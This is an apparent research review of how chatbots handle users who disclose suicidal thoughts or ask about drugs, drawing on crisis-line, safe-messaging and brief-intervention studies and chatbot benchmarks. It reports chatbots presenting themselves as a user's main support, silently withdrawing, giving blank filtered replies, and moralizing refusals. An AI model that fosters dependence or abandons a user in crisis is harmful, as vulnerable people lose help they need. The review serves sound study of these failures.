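The nearest thing to an active referral would be a button that opens a live chat with a crisis counsellor inside the same app. It should probably offer text as well as voice. When asked which they preferred, ResourceBot users chose text 81 times and calls 19 times. People could also let the chatbot send the counsellor a short summary so that they don't have to explain everything again. The chatbot would need to show them the summary first, since people who fear losing control of their information won't welcome a report they can't see.

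Permission also matters when a chatbot connects someone to a service. If the chatbot contacted the service automatically, it would confirm the fears of people who worry about the police, and they might then hide suicidal thoughts from chatbots. Routine referrals don't require overriding someone's wishes, though whether a chatbot should ever do so in an emergency is a separate question.

Before suggesting a new therapist, the chatbot could ask whether the person already has one. If so, it could help them write a message asking for an earlier appointment. The difference between 68% and 14% in the Lifeline study makes this an obvious thing to try, though part of it must reflect the kind of people who already had a therapist. For someone without one, the chatbot could look for affordable services that are open and taking new patients. It would have to check that the contact details were current,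 because giving someone a phone number that no longer works could be worse than giving them none.

A chatbot could also ask to check in the next day. This would copy only part of what the crisis centres did, because their callers heard from a trained person who could judge the danger and act on it. Some people might find an automated message caring, while others might feel watched. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots often return to a referral after the user has declined it, which suggests that companies would also have to make these messages easy to stop.

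Starting care is the hardest part for a chatbot to copy. It can't give someone buprenorphine, and a breathing exercise doesn't relieve distress as reliably as buprenorphine relieves withdrawal. But it could offer a short exercise while connecting the person to a counsellor, so they wouldn't have to choose between the two.

A company could test these options by randomly giving users a phone number, a one-tap connection, or a connection with a summary and a follow-up message. The crisis line would need to report how many people reached a counsellor, without revealing who they were, because a count of taps would include people who left before anyone answered. The company would also have to make sure the line had enough staff, since thousands more people contacting it could make everyone wait longer.

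## What kind of reply helps someone who discloses suicidal thoughts?

Someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die may not be asking for anything it needs to refuse. The best-supported way to reply is to ask directly about suicide, take the answer seriously and help the person plan how to stay safe, including by getting outside help. Most of the evidence for this comes from human helpers. Researchers have closely studied what chatbots write to suicidal users, but not what real users do afterwards.

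### Withholding methods without ending the conversation

If the person also asks about methods, a chatbot has good reason to refuse that part. Much of the evidence for this comes from research on the news media, which safe-messaging guidance is also based on. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks journalists not to describe methods, glamorize a suicide or say where it happened, and to include stories of coping and sources of help.

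*Association Between Suicide Reporting in the Media and Suicide* (Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, 2020) combined studies of suicide rates after news reports of a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% over the following weeks. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The studies were observational, but imitation is the most likely reason for the rise in that method. General reporting on suicide had no clear effect, so the danger seems to come from certain kinds of story rather than any mention of the subject.

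Some stories about suicidal thoughts may protect readers. In 2010, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared 497 Austrian newspaper items with later suicide rates. Rates tended to be lower after articles about people who had considered suicide but not acted on it. They called this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. A 2022 meta-analysis of randomized trials by the same research group found that stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts in vulnerable people. The effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which means that a person who had read such a story would have fewer suicidal thoughts than a person who had read something else about 56% of the time. The stories did not clearly make people more willing to seek help.

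The case for leaving out methods is probably stronger in a chatbot conversation than in a newspaper, because this user has just said they are suicidal and most newspaper readers are not. The WHO wrote the guidance for people whose audience can't reply, so it gives no reason to end the conversation. Its separate guidance for crisis lines, which hold private conversations, emphasizes non-judgmental support, confidentiality and practical steps towards safety, according to *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*. A chatbot can follow both sets of guidance by saying that it won't discuss methods and then asking what has happened.

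Coping stories are harder for a chatbot to adapt because it has no recovery of its own to describe and shouldn't invent one. It could link to a real person's account, but someone in acute distress might want to talk about their own situation before reading about a stranger's.

### Does asking about suicide make it more likely?

Many people avoid asking about suicide because they fear that asking will plant or strengthen the idea. In a 2015 survey described in *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of research ethics committee members worried that studies of suicide might increase participants' risk.

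Asking people about suicidal thoughts does not appear to increase those thoughts. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies, and none found a significant increase after researchers or clinicians asked. In two 2018 meta-analyses, DeCou and Schumann found no significant harm from assessing people for suicide risk, and Blades and colleagues found that questions and other material about suicide slightly reduced suicidal thoughts.

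One of the clearest tests of whether asking about suicide prompts suicidal thoughts was a randomized trial with 2,342 American high-school students, published by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in 2005. Half of the students completed a survey that included questions about suicide, and the other half completed it without them. Two days later, all the students answered the suicide questions. Of those who had already seen the questions, 4.7% reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students who were depressed or had previously attempted suicide seemed, if anything, to do better when the first survey included the questions.

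Asking also brings out things that people leave unsaid. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes language models built to judge how much support people needed from what they wrote. The models tended to miss suicidal thoughts until the researchers added a direct question about them. Some of the improvement came from how the study defined need, because the therapists who set the standard had rated each person's suicidal thoughts just beforehand. Still, a chatbot that waits for users to mention suicide will probably miss some people who have suicidal thoughts but don't bring them up.

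In most of these studies, a researcher or clinician could act on a worrying answer. A chatbot that asks "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" also has to respond well when the person says yes. If it then declines to talk about the subject, the person has made a painful disclosure and received no help. None of the studies above tested how that affects people.

### What counsellors do on calls that go well

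Brian Mishara and colleagues (2007) listened in on 2,611 calls to 14 helplines and analysed 1,431 crisis calls in detail. Calls tended to end better when the helper showed empathy and respect, made good contact with the caller and worked with them on the problem. Active listening techniques, such as restating what the caller has said, did not predict better outcomes.

Chatbots can easily restate a person's feelings, since "It sounds like you're feeling overwhelmed" fits almost anyone in distress. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* (Schwab-Reese, Short and colleagues, 2024) examined 314 text and chat conversations with an American child abuse hotline. In the conversations that users rated best, counsellors tended to make fewer remarks about emotions and to fit their comments more closely to the person's situation. Most of these users were under 18 and had not contacted a suicide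 line, but they were typing to a stranger, as chatbot users do.

Suicidal callers seem to value the same things. Gould and colleagues asked the 437 callers in their 2025 study how much the counsellor had connected with them, solved problems with them and helped them stay safe. Callers who gave higher ratings on any of these were more likely to say the call had helped a lot, and less likely to have had suicidal thoughts since. Receiving a referral for mental health care was not related to any of the outcomes.

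The same callers rated both the counsellor and the result, so general gratitude could explain much of the link between the two ratings. Referrals may still help despite the finding about them, because the margin of error allows for a moderate benefit and counsellors may have referred people with more serious problems more often.

The evidence on training is stronger. In Gould and Cross's *Impact of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training*, a study of 1,507 monitored calls, counsellors who had taken a course called ASIST got better results than those who had not. But they were no more likely to show empathy, build rapport or let callers talk about their feelings, and they did not assess suicide risk more thoroughly, according to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center. The researchers linked the improvement to counsellors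 who explored callers' reasons for living and the friends or relatives they could turn to. Perhaps most counsellors were already warm, and what they talked about made the difference.

Even a good conversation may change little at first. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* cites a study by Mishara and colleagues in which suicidal urgency fell during the conversation for 16% of users, rose for 8% and stayed the same for 76%. Callers report far more encouraging results when researchers interview them. If a user still feels suicidal after several replies, that doesn't mean talking has failed.

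Interviews with callers show how a referral can go wrong. Trail, O'Gorman and colleagues (2024), in *Put your personality into the call*, interviewed 16 Australian men who had used helplines. One man said that when he disclosed suicidal thoughts, the counsellor recommended calling an ambulance. He compared this to arriving at an emergency department where nobody asks "where's the pain?", and said he sometimes ended such calls feeling no better. Another man found his counsellor so scripted that he joked about having the script emailed to him.

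Other men wanted more direction. One said he had been in no state to make decisions and needed someone to tell him what to do. Another suggested that counsellors ask callers whether they want someone to listen or help finding a solution. A chatbot could easily ask the same question. The 16 men were volunteers who were comfortable talking about their experiences, so the interviews can't show how common each preference is.

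### Making a plan instead of asking for a promise

Clinicians have often asked suicidal patients to promise, sometimes in writing, not to harm themselves. There is little evidence that these no-suicide contracts work. They include no guidance on how to get through a bad night, and a patient may agree just to end the conversation.

A safety plan sets out what the person will do as a crisis builds. In the version developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown, the person and the helper write down:

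1. signs that a crisis may be starting
2. things the person can do alone to take their mind off it
3. people and places that can distract them
4. friends or relatives they can ask for help
5. professionals and crisis services they can contact
6. ways to make their surroundings safer

Someone in immediate danger should go straight to the plan's fifth item. The other five can still help a person who doesn't want to call a crisis line.

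Craig Bryan and colleagues (2017) compared the two approaches by randomly assigning 97 American soldiers at risk of suicide to a contract or a crisis response plan, a short plan similar to the safety plan. Over six months, an estimated 19% of those with a contract attempted suicide, compared with 5% of those with a plan. These estimates are based on attempts by only five people in the contract group and three in the plan group, so the true difference could be much smaller.

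Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments in American veterans' hospitals. Five departments gave patients a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and four provided their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.0% of patients who received the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care, a difference of about one patient in 44. The researchers did not assign patients to hospitals at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The phone calls may account for part of the benefit.

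Among the Lifeline callers whom Gould and colleagues interviewed, 77% of those who had made a plan for future crises said the call had helped a lot, compared with 59% of those who had not. But the two groups were about equally likely to have had suicidal thoughts since the call. A plan may still succeed if the thoughts return, because it is meant to keep people from acting on them.

Gorka, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Trial of a Single Session of Crisis Response Planning for Youth*, tested whether planning could work by chat. They randomly assigned 51 adolescents with recent suicidal thoughts to make a crisis response plan by chat, make one in person, or complete a safety plan alone online. Participants found all three acceptable. Two weeks later, about 40% reported no suicidal thoughts in the past week, with no difference between the groups.

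With about 17 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any difference smaller than a doubling of that 40%. Everyone also made some kind of plan, so the trial can't show how much planning helped. Scores on a scale of suicidal thinking fell in the chat and self-guided groups but not in the in-person group. This is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that planning has to happen face to face.

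A chatbot could go through the six items with a user without revealing anything it should withhold. For instance, it could ask who the person would feel able to text at two in the morning and help them write the message. It should also suggest keeping a copy somewhere easy to find, since the person may not return to the same conversation in the next crisis. No one knows whether a plan made with a chatbot would work as well as one made with a clinician.

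### What chatbots do when the user says no

When a user discloses suicidal thoughts, current chatbots almost always recommend outside help, but Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbots differ greatly in what they do next. In their study, a simulated user opened with one of 15 disclosures, ranging from a wish not to wake up, to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a scripted line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". After up to ten refusals, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

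The researchers counted how many times the user had to say no before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped at once and averaged 0.01, while Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 9.94 out of 10. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first "no" in at least half of their conversations. In 27% of all conversations, the chatbot still recommended outside help after the tenth "no".

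The table covers six of the chatbots. The first five columns of figures show the percentage of replies that did each thing while the user was declining help. The last column shows the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot returned to the referral after the subject changed.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Advised limiting access to means | Asked what stood in the way | Offered to keep talking | Returned to the referral |
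|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 1.6 | 94.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.6 | 97.0 | 64.7 | 1.0 | 97.7 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 43.1 | 98.4 | 66.1 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5 | 79.9 | 4.2 | 12.2 | 96.7 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 28.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 asked about the user's safety in every reply, and in 76% of conversations it brought up outside help again later. Its average of 0.01 makes it look as if it gave up on outside help, because the researchers stopped counting at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that waits for a better moment to mention help again therefore scores the same as one that never does. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came closer to never mentioning it again. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral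 but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe.

The chatbots rarely asked why the person didn't want help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what stood in the way. That figure is weighted toward the most persistent chatbots, which wrote a large share of those replies, but even GLM 5.3, which asked most often, did so in only 12% of its replies. Without asking, a chatbot can't tell whether the person is afraid of the police, short of money or put off by an earlier call.

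Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). In one conversation, when the user first said no, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere", though it also asked about the user's safety. That reply might comfort someone, but a chatbot can't be with them in person, and families have linked several deaths to long conversations with chatbots.

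In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. In OpenAI's two pairs, the newer model kept recommending it for about half as long on average. The researchers could not tell why. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Laws like this may help explain why chatbots' first referrals are so uniform, but they don't specify what a chatbot should do if the user declines.

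### Is it better to repeat the referral or to drop it?

Nobody knows what kind of reply helps someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. The study by Nepal and colleagues had no real users, so it could not measure whether anyone was better off. They call the right amount of persistence an open question.

The main argument for repeating a referral is that people may later become willing to seek help, and their level of danger can change too. A person can go from thinking about suicide to attempting it within days, hours or even minutes. One man whom Trail and colleagues interviewed ignored his counsellor's encouragement to seek further support, but later began seeing a psychologist regularly. He described the helpline as the first barrier he had to get past, and didn't think the counsellor could have done more to persuade him at the time.

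However, a user who has already turned down a crisis line learns nothing from seeing the same number again. The repetition may also make them feel pressured and resist the suggestion, or make the chatbot seem to be following a script. If they then close the window, the chatbot can't ask about their safety or help them make a safety plan. Not mentioning the crisis line again avoids this, but could leave someone in danger relying on the chatbot alone.

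A third option would be to ask what keeps the person from getting help. Nepal and colleagues point to gatekeeper training, which teaches people such as school staff to ask about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. Persuading someone means understanding what holds them back and helping them overcome it. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Messages that answered people's stated objections seemed to help on the Koko app but not on the Dutch helpline's website. Those messages were short and prewritten, whereas a chatbot could ask follow-up questions and look for a service that suits the person.

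Until someone tests these options, a chatbot could reasonably ask once what stands in the way of getting outside help, respond to the answer and keep working out how the person will stay safe. It could suggest outside help again if the danger grew or the objection no longer applied. The case for persisting is strongest when someone says they are about to act, because they may need another person with them quickly. The chatbots in the study adjusted only slightly for this. They persisted through an average of 1.26 more rejections after a disclosure of intent than after a passive wish to be dead, whereas the most and least persistent chatbots differed by almost ten rejections.

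A company could randomly assign users who decline a first referral to receive a repeated referral, a question about obstacles, or continued conversation about safety. It would need to count how many reached a service and ask how suicidal they felt at the end of the conversation. Their answers may also help predict how they feel in the following weeks. In *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007), callers' intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest predictor of whether they were still suicidal two or three weeks later.

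### Do chatbots withdraw as the signs of danger build up?

A chatbot can also withdraw from a conversation without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 American therapists and trainees to play clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In each message, the fictional client revealed one of seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness, a stressful event or a past attempt. After every reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the person to seek support, given a specific resource and invited them to say more.

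Almost all of the 829 replies showed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource and only 14% invited the person to keep talking about the problem. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from 5% at the start to 0.8% by the seventh message. A user who receives kind words and advice to talk to someone else, but no further question, might well take the reply as a polite way of ending the conversation.

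The study doesn't show that signs of danger caused the change. Every message added another risk factor, so the conversations became more worrying as they got longer, and the researchers had no long conversations about harmless subjects for comparison. The model also became more likely to acknowledge the risk as the conversation continued, so it didn't withdraw in every respect.

OLMo-2-32b is also unrepresentative of current chatbots. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in more than 80% of their replies while the user was declining help. Some of these offers were easy to make because the user kept asking to go on talking. The three exceptions were two Gemini Flash models and Grok 4.7, which also kept giving the referral longest.

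### Recognizing a crisis and doing enough about it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, is the most detailed test of what chatbots say to people in crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Each conversation has its own checklist of what a good reply should do, which a language model drafted and a clinician then revised heavily. Three other language models marked the final replies of 25 models against the checklists, and their marks agreed well with those of clinicians who marked a sample.

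The table shows the percentage of checklist items that the models met, giving more weight to items that clinicians considered important.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2 | 99.2 |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Show compassion | 85.2 | 96.9 |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5 | 93.3 |
| Offer resources the person can use | 70.3 | 86.6 |
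| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0 | 74.6 |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3 | 84.6 |

The first row seems to conflict with the refusal survey by Li and colleagues, in which about 40% of refusals concerning suicide and self-harm included a negative judgment of the request. But the survey covered only refusals, mostly of harmful requests. Chatbots may rarely judge people who say they are suffering, but do so more often when those people ask for something forbidden.

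The result that drew the most attention was that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model had fully recognized the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource step on the checklist. Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 of these failures and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual problem was that the advice was incomplete or too general for the person's situation. Nix (2026) therefore overstated the finding in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, an article for TIME, which summarized the research as showing that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

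This largely removes the apparent conflict with Nepal and colleagues, who found a referral in every conversation. Only 5.5% of the sampled failures never offered a route to help, or about 2% of all the conversations in which a model recognized the crisis. Differences in scoring explain much of the remaining conflict. Nepal and colleagues counted any suggestion to contact another person, while DistressBench requires particular steps to appear in the last reply. In 21% of the sampled multi-turn failures, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the last reply. This resembles the dropped referrals in Nepal and colleagues' study, although the simulated users in DistressBench had not necessarily declined anything.

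The conversations also differed in how openly people expressed their distress. Nepal and colleagues used plain statements about wanting to die, while some DistressBench users only hint at it. Other tests suggest hints are harder for chatbots to handle. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark by the company Mpathic in which models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did worse with eating disorders, where users may present a dangerous behaviour as discipline or fitness.

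Transluce, an AI research organization, reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 after simulating more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI models. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. A chatbot may therefore never offer help to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts through a character in a story.

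One model that Rein and colleagues tested gave no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The model gave no reply in 34% of conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but in fewer than 1% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusals would score each blank reply as a success, even though the user received no explanation or support.

A higher score on DistressBench does not necessarily mean a better reply for the person reading it. Longer replies tend to meet more checklist items. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis may not finish a reply that long. Rein and colleagues also found only a weak link between the scores and clinicians' overall judgment of a reply. The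 low figure for disclaimers is especially hard to interpret, because the drafting template put a disclaimer item on every checklist and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met it.

The researchers showed models two replies, one that met a checklist item and one that missed it, and asked which was the better message to send. The models usually chose the reply that missed the item, although they could nearly always identify the one that met it when told what to look for. When the missing item was a resource, 39% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. The models may have poor judgment about what a suicidal person needs, or the clinicians may have asked for more than one message should contain. Finding out which is true would require a study that gives both kinds of reply to real people and follows them up.

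## How much can one short exchange achieve?

A user may read one reply from a chatbot and never raise the subject again. Doctors and nurses also often have only a few minutes with a patient, and researchers have run more than 100 randomized trials of what they can achieve in that time. On average, a short conversation leads heavy drinkers to drink slightly less and a few more smokers to quit, but it seems to have little or no effect on drug use. Changing only the wording of a chatbot's reply would probably have an even smaller effect.

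### What happens in a brief intervention

Health workers mostly offer brief interventions to people who came about something else. *From Efficacy to Effectiveness and Beyond* (O'Donnell, Wallace and Kaner, 2014) summarizes the core elements of these interventions as FRAMES: feedback, responsibility, advice, menu, empathy and self-efficacy.

Suppose a man sees a nurse about his blood pressure, and a short questionnaire shows that he drinks about 30 British units of alcohol a week (a unit is 8 grams). The nurse starts with feedback: "That's about twice the recommended limit, and more than most men drink." He says he needs a drink to unwind after work. She answers with empathy, "It sounds as though work has been exhausting", and then advises him, "Cutting down would help your blood pressure." She leaves the responsibility with him by adding, "It's up to you whether you change anything."

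When he asks what he would have to do, she offers a menu of options: keeping some days free of alcohol, switching to weaker beer or no longer keeping any at home. He likes the idea of alcohol-free weekdays but doubts he can keep it up. To strengthen his self-efficacy, meaning his confidence that he can change, she reminds him that he gave up drinking for a month last year. They write down a goal, and the conversation ends after about ten minutes.

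The refusals of the MDMA question contain very few of the six FRAMES elements. A bare decline leaves out all of them. A referral gives advice only about whom to ask. A prescribed alternative advises the person what to do, but it offers one option instead of a menu and makes the choice for them. Responsibility in FRAMES means telling people that the decision is theirs, so a moralizing refusal does not provide it by blaming them.

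A chatbot could easily add a kind sentence to any of these refusals. Adding feedback is harder because the chatbot would first have to ask what the person takes and how often, and a refusal usually ends discussion of the subject.

However, the FRAMES elements are not proven to be what makes a brief intervention work. O'Donnell and colleagues cite evidence that an intervention needs at least two of feedback, advice and goal-setting to reduce drinking. They also cite a study in which the supposedly essential features of these conversations did not consistently predict how much people drank afterwards. Refusals lack most of what a brief intervention normally includes, but nobody knows how much each missing element matters.

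### Small changes in drinking and smoking

*Effectiveness of brief alcohol interventions in primary care populations* (Kaner, Beyer and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review, provides the best estimate for alcohol. Its main analysis combined 34 trials with 15,197 participants who drank heavily but had not come for help with their drinking. A year later, those who had received a brief intervention were drinking 20 grams less alcohol a week than those who had received little or nothing, with a margin of error from 12 to 28 grams. That is about a pint of beer a week, or 8% of what the comparison group drank.

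Their pattern of drinking changed less. They had about one fewer binge every 12 weeks, and the amount they drank on a typical drinking day hardly differed.

Even the 20-gram reduction may be an overestimate. Participants reported their own drinking and often knew which treatment they had received, so some may have given the answer they thought the nurse wanted. The 2007 version of the review found a reduction of 38 grams. The estimate may have fallen because people in later trials drank less to begin with and so had less to cut.

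An average reduction of 20 grams could mean that everyone drank slightly less or that a few people cut down a lot. Results for smoking are easier to interpret because researchers count the people who quit. About 2 or 3 in every 100 smokers quit without help, and brief advice from a doctor adds another 1 to 3, according to Cochrane's *Does advice from doctors encourage people who smoke to quit*. The review counted people as having quit only if they were not smoking at least six months later.

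*Effectiveness of Very Brief Advice on Tobacco Cessation* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 trials of even shorter conversations, lasting three minutes or less. It estimated one extra quitter for every 73 people advised, based on people's own reports of whether they had quit. In the six trials that checked with breath, saliva or urine tests, the estimate was one for every 256, and the margin of error just included no effect.

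The largest of these trials is probably the closest match to a chatbot's reply. Doctors at hospital clinics in Guangdong, China, spent 30 seconds reading smokers a script that warned them about smoking, advised them to quit and referred them to a clinic. Other smokers heard 30 seconds about eating fruit and vegetables. After a year, 8.0% of those who heard the smoking script said they had not smoked in the past month, compared with 6.9% of the others. But tests confirmed this for only 0.83% of each group. Many who had quit may not have come back for a test, so the identical figures don't prove the script failed. The doctors also handed out a leaflet and a card, and smokers may take a warning more seriously from a doctor than from a chatbot.

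### Does a longer conversation do more?

*Effectiveness of screening and brief alcohol intervention in primary care (SIPS trial)* (Kaner, Bland and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a longer conversation helps more than a few sentences, with 756 risky drinkers at general practices in England. Staff told all of them that their answers to a screening questionnaire suggested they were drinking too much, and gave them a leaflet. Some practices also gave patients five minutes of structured advice, and others gave them that advice plus an appointment for 20 minutes of counselling based on motivational interviewing.

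The odds in the table show how likely patients in each group were to score below the threshold for risky drinking, relative to the leaflet group.

| Outcome | Leaflet and feedback | Plus 5 minutes of advice | Plus 20 minutes of counselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a low-risk score at 6 months | 1 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Odds of a low-risk score at 12 months | 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| "Trying to cut down" at 6 months | 32% | 34% | 45% |
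| "Trying to cut down" at 12 months | 32% | 37% | 48% |

The differences in drinking were small enough to be due to chance, and if anything they favoured the leaflet. Patients offered counselling were more motivated to drink less and slightly more satisfied with how staff had treated them. Anyone judging the three approaches by motivation or satisfaction would therefore have chosen counselling, even though it did not measurably reduce risky drinking. Only 57% of the patients offered counselling came back for it, which may have hidden some benefit.

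*Brief intervention content matters* (McCambridge, 2013) reproduces the script of about 60 words that staff used when they handed over the leaflet. Staff told patients that they were "drinking alcohol above safe levels", which may be harmful, and pointed them to the leaflet and the contact details on the back. The script contains no moral judgment and could pass for a chatbot's reply.

In every group, more patients had a low-risk score at six months than at the start. The SIPS researchers therefore suggested that feedback and a leaflet may be all that most patients need. But the trial had no untreated group, so the patients might have improved anyway. People often join a study when their drinking is at its worst, and answering questions about it can prompt them to cut down. PRE-EMPT, another large British trial that year, compared patients whose clinicians had been trained to discuss lifestyle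 changes with patients whose clinicians had not yet been trained, and found no effect on drinking. McCambridge, who worked on PRE-EMPT, accepts that a leaflet and a few words may be enough for some people but points out that nobody knows which ones.

A second SIPS trial, *The Effectiveness of Alcohol Screening and Brief Intervention in Emergency Departments*, compared the same three approaches among 1,204 patients and again found no difference. But its margins of error were so wide that it could have missed a large difference.

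These results give a developer little reason to expect that a long, supportive reply will reduce drinking more than a short, factual one. They also don't show that the short reply works. The patients had just answered questions about their drinking, which may have affected them more than the script did. A chatbot that copied the script without asking the questions could lose whatever benefit there was.

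### Why drugs may be different

The success of brief interventions for alcohol led the US government to spend about half a billion dollars over a decade on programmes that covered drugs as well. Then two large trials, published together in 2014, found no benefit for drug use.

In *Screening and Brief Intervention for Drug Use in Primary Care*, Saitz, Palfai and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 528 patients at a Boston hospital clinic who used illegal drugs or misused prescription drugs to three groups. One group had a structured interview of 10 to 15 minutes, one had 30 to 45 minutes of motivational interviewing, and one had neither. All the patients received a list of services. Six months later, patients in each group were using their main drug on an average of 11 or 12 days a month, and hair tests also showed no difference between the groups.

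Roy-Byrne and colleagues (2014), in *Brief intervention for problem drug use in safety-net primary care settings*, studied 868 patients at seven clinics for people on low incomes in Washington State. Three months after a session of motivational interviewing, patients were using the problem drug they used most often on 2.5 fewer days a month. Those who received only a handout and a list of services cut down by 3.4 days. The margin of error rules out the session having reduced use by more than about half a day a month compared with the handout and list.

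*Screening and Brief Intervention for Unhealthy Drug Use* (Saitz, 2014) describes a trial that succeeded, in which a single conversation raised the share of people abstaining from cocaine by 5 percentage points and from opioids by 9, with hair tests supporting the result. A World Health Organization trial with 731 people found an overall difference of 2 points on a scale that runs to 338, and the comparison group improved more at the American site. Saitz concludes that there is little evidence that the approach works for drugs in primary care.

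He suggests that the difference comes partly from what people already know. Many heavy drinkers think they drink a normal amount, so learning that they drink more than most people can surprise them. People who use illegal drugs usually know the risks and know that others disapprove, but use them anyway. If he is right, a chatbot that tells someone that taking MDMA is illegal and wrong is repeating what they already knew when they chose to take it.

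Drug use also varies more, so the same conversation is unlikely to suit everyone. The patients in these trials ranged from occasional cannabis users to people who injected heroin, and some people misuse painkillers because they are in pain.

Part of the contrast with alcohol may come from how researchers measured the results. The two large drug trials checked people's reports against laboratory tests, while most alcohol trials relied on the reports alone. Saitz notes that few alcohol trials have found effects on biological or clinical outcomes. Brief interventions for alcohol may therefore achieve less than people report, and the gap between alcohol and drugs may be smaller than it looks.

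The trials also differ from the MDMA example because clinic staff found the patients by screening them, while the chatbot's user raised the subject to ask something specific. Brief interventions seem to work better among people who seek help, though asking how to take a drug safely isn't the same as wanting to stop. The drug trials mainly measured how often people used drugs, so they can't show whether accurate safety advice would have prevented harm.

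### Programs and single sessions without a counsellor

Computer programs can also reduce drinking, which suggests that the benefit doesn't depend entirely on talking to a person. Beyer, Lynch and Kaner (2018), in *Brief Interventions in Primary Care*, found 57 trials of digital interventions, with 34,390 participants. On average, people who received the interventions drank less than people in the comparison groups. Five trials compared a program directly with a health worker and found no difference, but they had only 390 participants in total and could easily have missed a difference as large as 20 grams of alcohol a week.

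The benefit appears to fade. *Computer-Based Interventions for Problematic Alcohol Use*, which summarizes earlier reviews, describes an analysis in which people who had used a program drank 33 grams less alcohol a week than the comparison group at three months. The difference was 15 grams between six months and a year and about 7 grams after that, though this last difference could be due to chance.

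These programs predate today's chatbots, which can respond to almost anything a user types. This flexibility might make chatbots more persuasive, but it also makes their replies less predictable.

Mental health researchers have tested single-session interventions for a wider range of problems, partly because many people never return for a second session. Northwestern University's *When it comes to therapy sessions, sometimes just one can help* announced a 2025 review of this work, led by the psychologist Jessica Schleider, which covered 24 earlier reviews and 415 trials. The 83% figure in the announcement's subheading is the share of earlier reviews that found a benefit for at least one of several outcomes, such as depression, substance use or starting treatment, though the subheading could give the impression that 83% of the trials succeeded.

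The announcement doesn't give the size of the benefits or describe the comparison groups. The comparison matters because almost any session is likely to look better against a waiting list than against another form of support. The exercise for adolescents reduced depression more than a supportive alternative did, which is a harder test than comparison with a waiting list.

A single-session intervention also requires much more from a person than reading a reply. Schleider's laboratory offers 15-minute online programs that each teach one skill or idea, such as self-compassion. A refusal that ends with "be kind to yourself" mentions self-compassion without teaching it. The single-session results therefore support offering a short exercise more than they support rewording a refusal.

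### How much could wording alone change?

Most of these trials compare a helpful conversation with little or no conversation. Changing the style of a refusal is a smaller change, because the user gets a few sentences either way. The full effect of a brief intervention is therefore a reasonable upper limit on how much a better-worded refusal could improve a habit. That limit is about 20 grams less alcohol a week for drinking, and one to three extra quitters per 100 people for smoking.

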